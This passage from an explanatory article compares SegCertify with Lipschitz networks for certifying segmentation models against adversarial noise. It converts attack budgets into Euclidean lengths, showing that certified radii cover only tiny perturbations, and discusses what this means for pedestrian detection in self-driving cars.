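| 0.1 | SegCertify | 80 | 62.1 s | 83.1% |
| 0.17 | Lipschitz network | 1 | about 0.1 s | 77.3% |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 60 | 60.3 s | 38.9% |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 120 | 63.3 s | 84.8% |

With enough runs, SegCertify certifies more pixels than the Lipschitz network, especially at the larger radius. But it takes about a minute per image, which is too slow for a moving car. The Lipschitz network is about 600 times as fast, and Massena and colleagues call it compatible with real-time use. However, it still takes a tenth of a second per image on an A100, a data-centre card, which is twice the interval between frames for a camera running at 20 frames per second.

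The approach also restricts network design. Massena and colleagues left out transformers such as SegFormer because standard attention layers have no Lipschitz constant. Methods that use formal logic to check a trained network scale even less well. The segmentation networks in the main verification competitions have fewer than a million parameters, whereas Dilated-Net, one of the networks that Arnab and colleagues attacked, has about 128 million.

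### How small the certified changes are

A radius of 0.1 and a budget of 8 grey levels measure different things, because the radius limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, with colour values between 0 and 1. To compare them, one can convert the noise from the attacks into Euclidean lengths. An image of 1024 × 1024 pixels has 3,145,728 colour values, so changing all of them by 8 grey levels gives:

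$$\frac{8}{255} \times \sqrt{3{,}145{,}728} \approx 55.6$$

This is more than 500 times the certified radius. Other perturbations compare as follows:

| Perturbation | Euclidean length | Multiple of the 0.1 radius |
|---|---|---|
| Every value by 10 grey levels | 69.6 | 696 |
| Every value by 8 grey levels | 55.6 | 556 |
| Every value by 1 grey level | 7.0 | 70 |
| The 1,500 values of a 500-pixel pedestrian by 10 grey levels | 1.5 | 15 |
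| Ten values by 8 grey levels | 0.1 | 1 |

The certificate therefore covers an attacker who changes ten colour values, in about three pixels, by 8 grey levels each. If the change is spread over the whole image, a length of 0.1 allows about 0.014 grey levels per value, far less than the one-level step an 8-bit image can store. Ordinary camera noise of one grey level per value is about 70 times larger than the certificate covers.

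The network may still withstand noise larger than the certified radius. The certificate assumes that the attacker can produce any change in the output that the Lipschitz constant allows, and most of these changes are impossible in practice. When Massena and colleagues tested their networks on pet photographs with three strong attacks, the accuracy stayed above the certified level, and the gap grew with the size of the perturbation. The true robustness lies between the certificate and the result of the best attack, but at ε = 8 the certificate gives no information about it.

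One version of the certificate needs no correct labels, so a car could compute it while driving. It proves that every image within the radius gets the same label at a given pixel. If the received frame has already been attacked with noise shorter than the radius, the original frame is one of those images, so the attack can't have changed that label. The nearest-neighbour noise at ε = 10 is far too large for this to help.

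Certified pixel accuracy also doesn't guarantee that a model will detect pedestrians. At a radius of 0.1, it is 81.8%, so an average of about 191,000 pixels per image have no guarantee, enough to cover 380 pedestrians of 500 pixels each. Pixels showing people are probably over-represented among these, because pixels on small objects and along edges tend to have close logits and therefore small certified radii.

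Massena and colleagues show how to certify a single class instead, by counting only the pixels that belong to it. They tested this on detecting polyps in colonoscopy images. At a radius of 0.1, they could guarantee only that the network would miss at most 61% of the polyp pixels, and at 0.3, at most 87%. These figures include pixels that the network misses even without an attack. The same calculation for the person class on Cityscapes would directly bound the share of person pixels that the network could miss under the nearest-neighbour attack, though only for perturbations this small.
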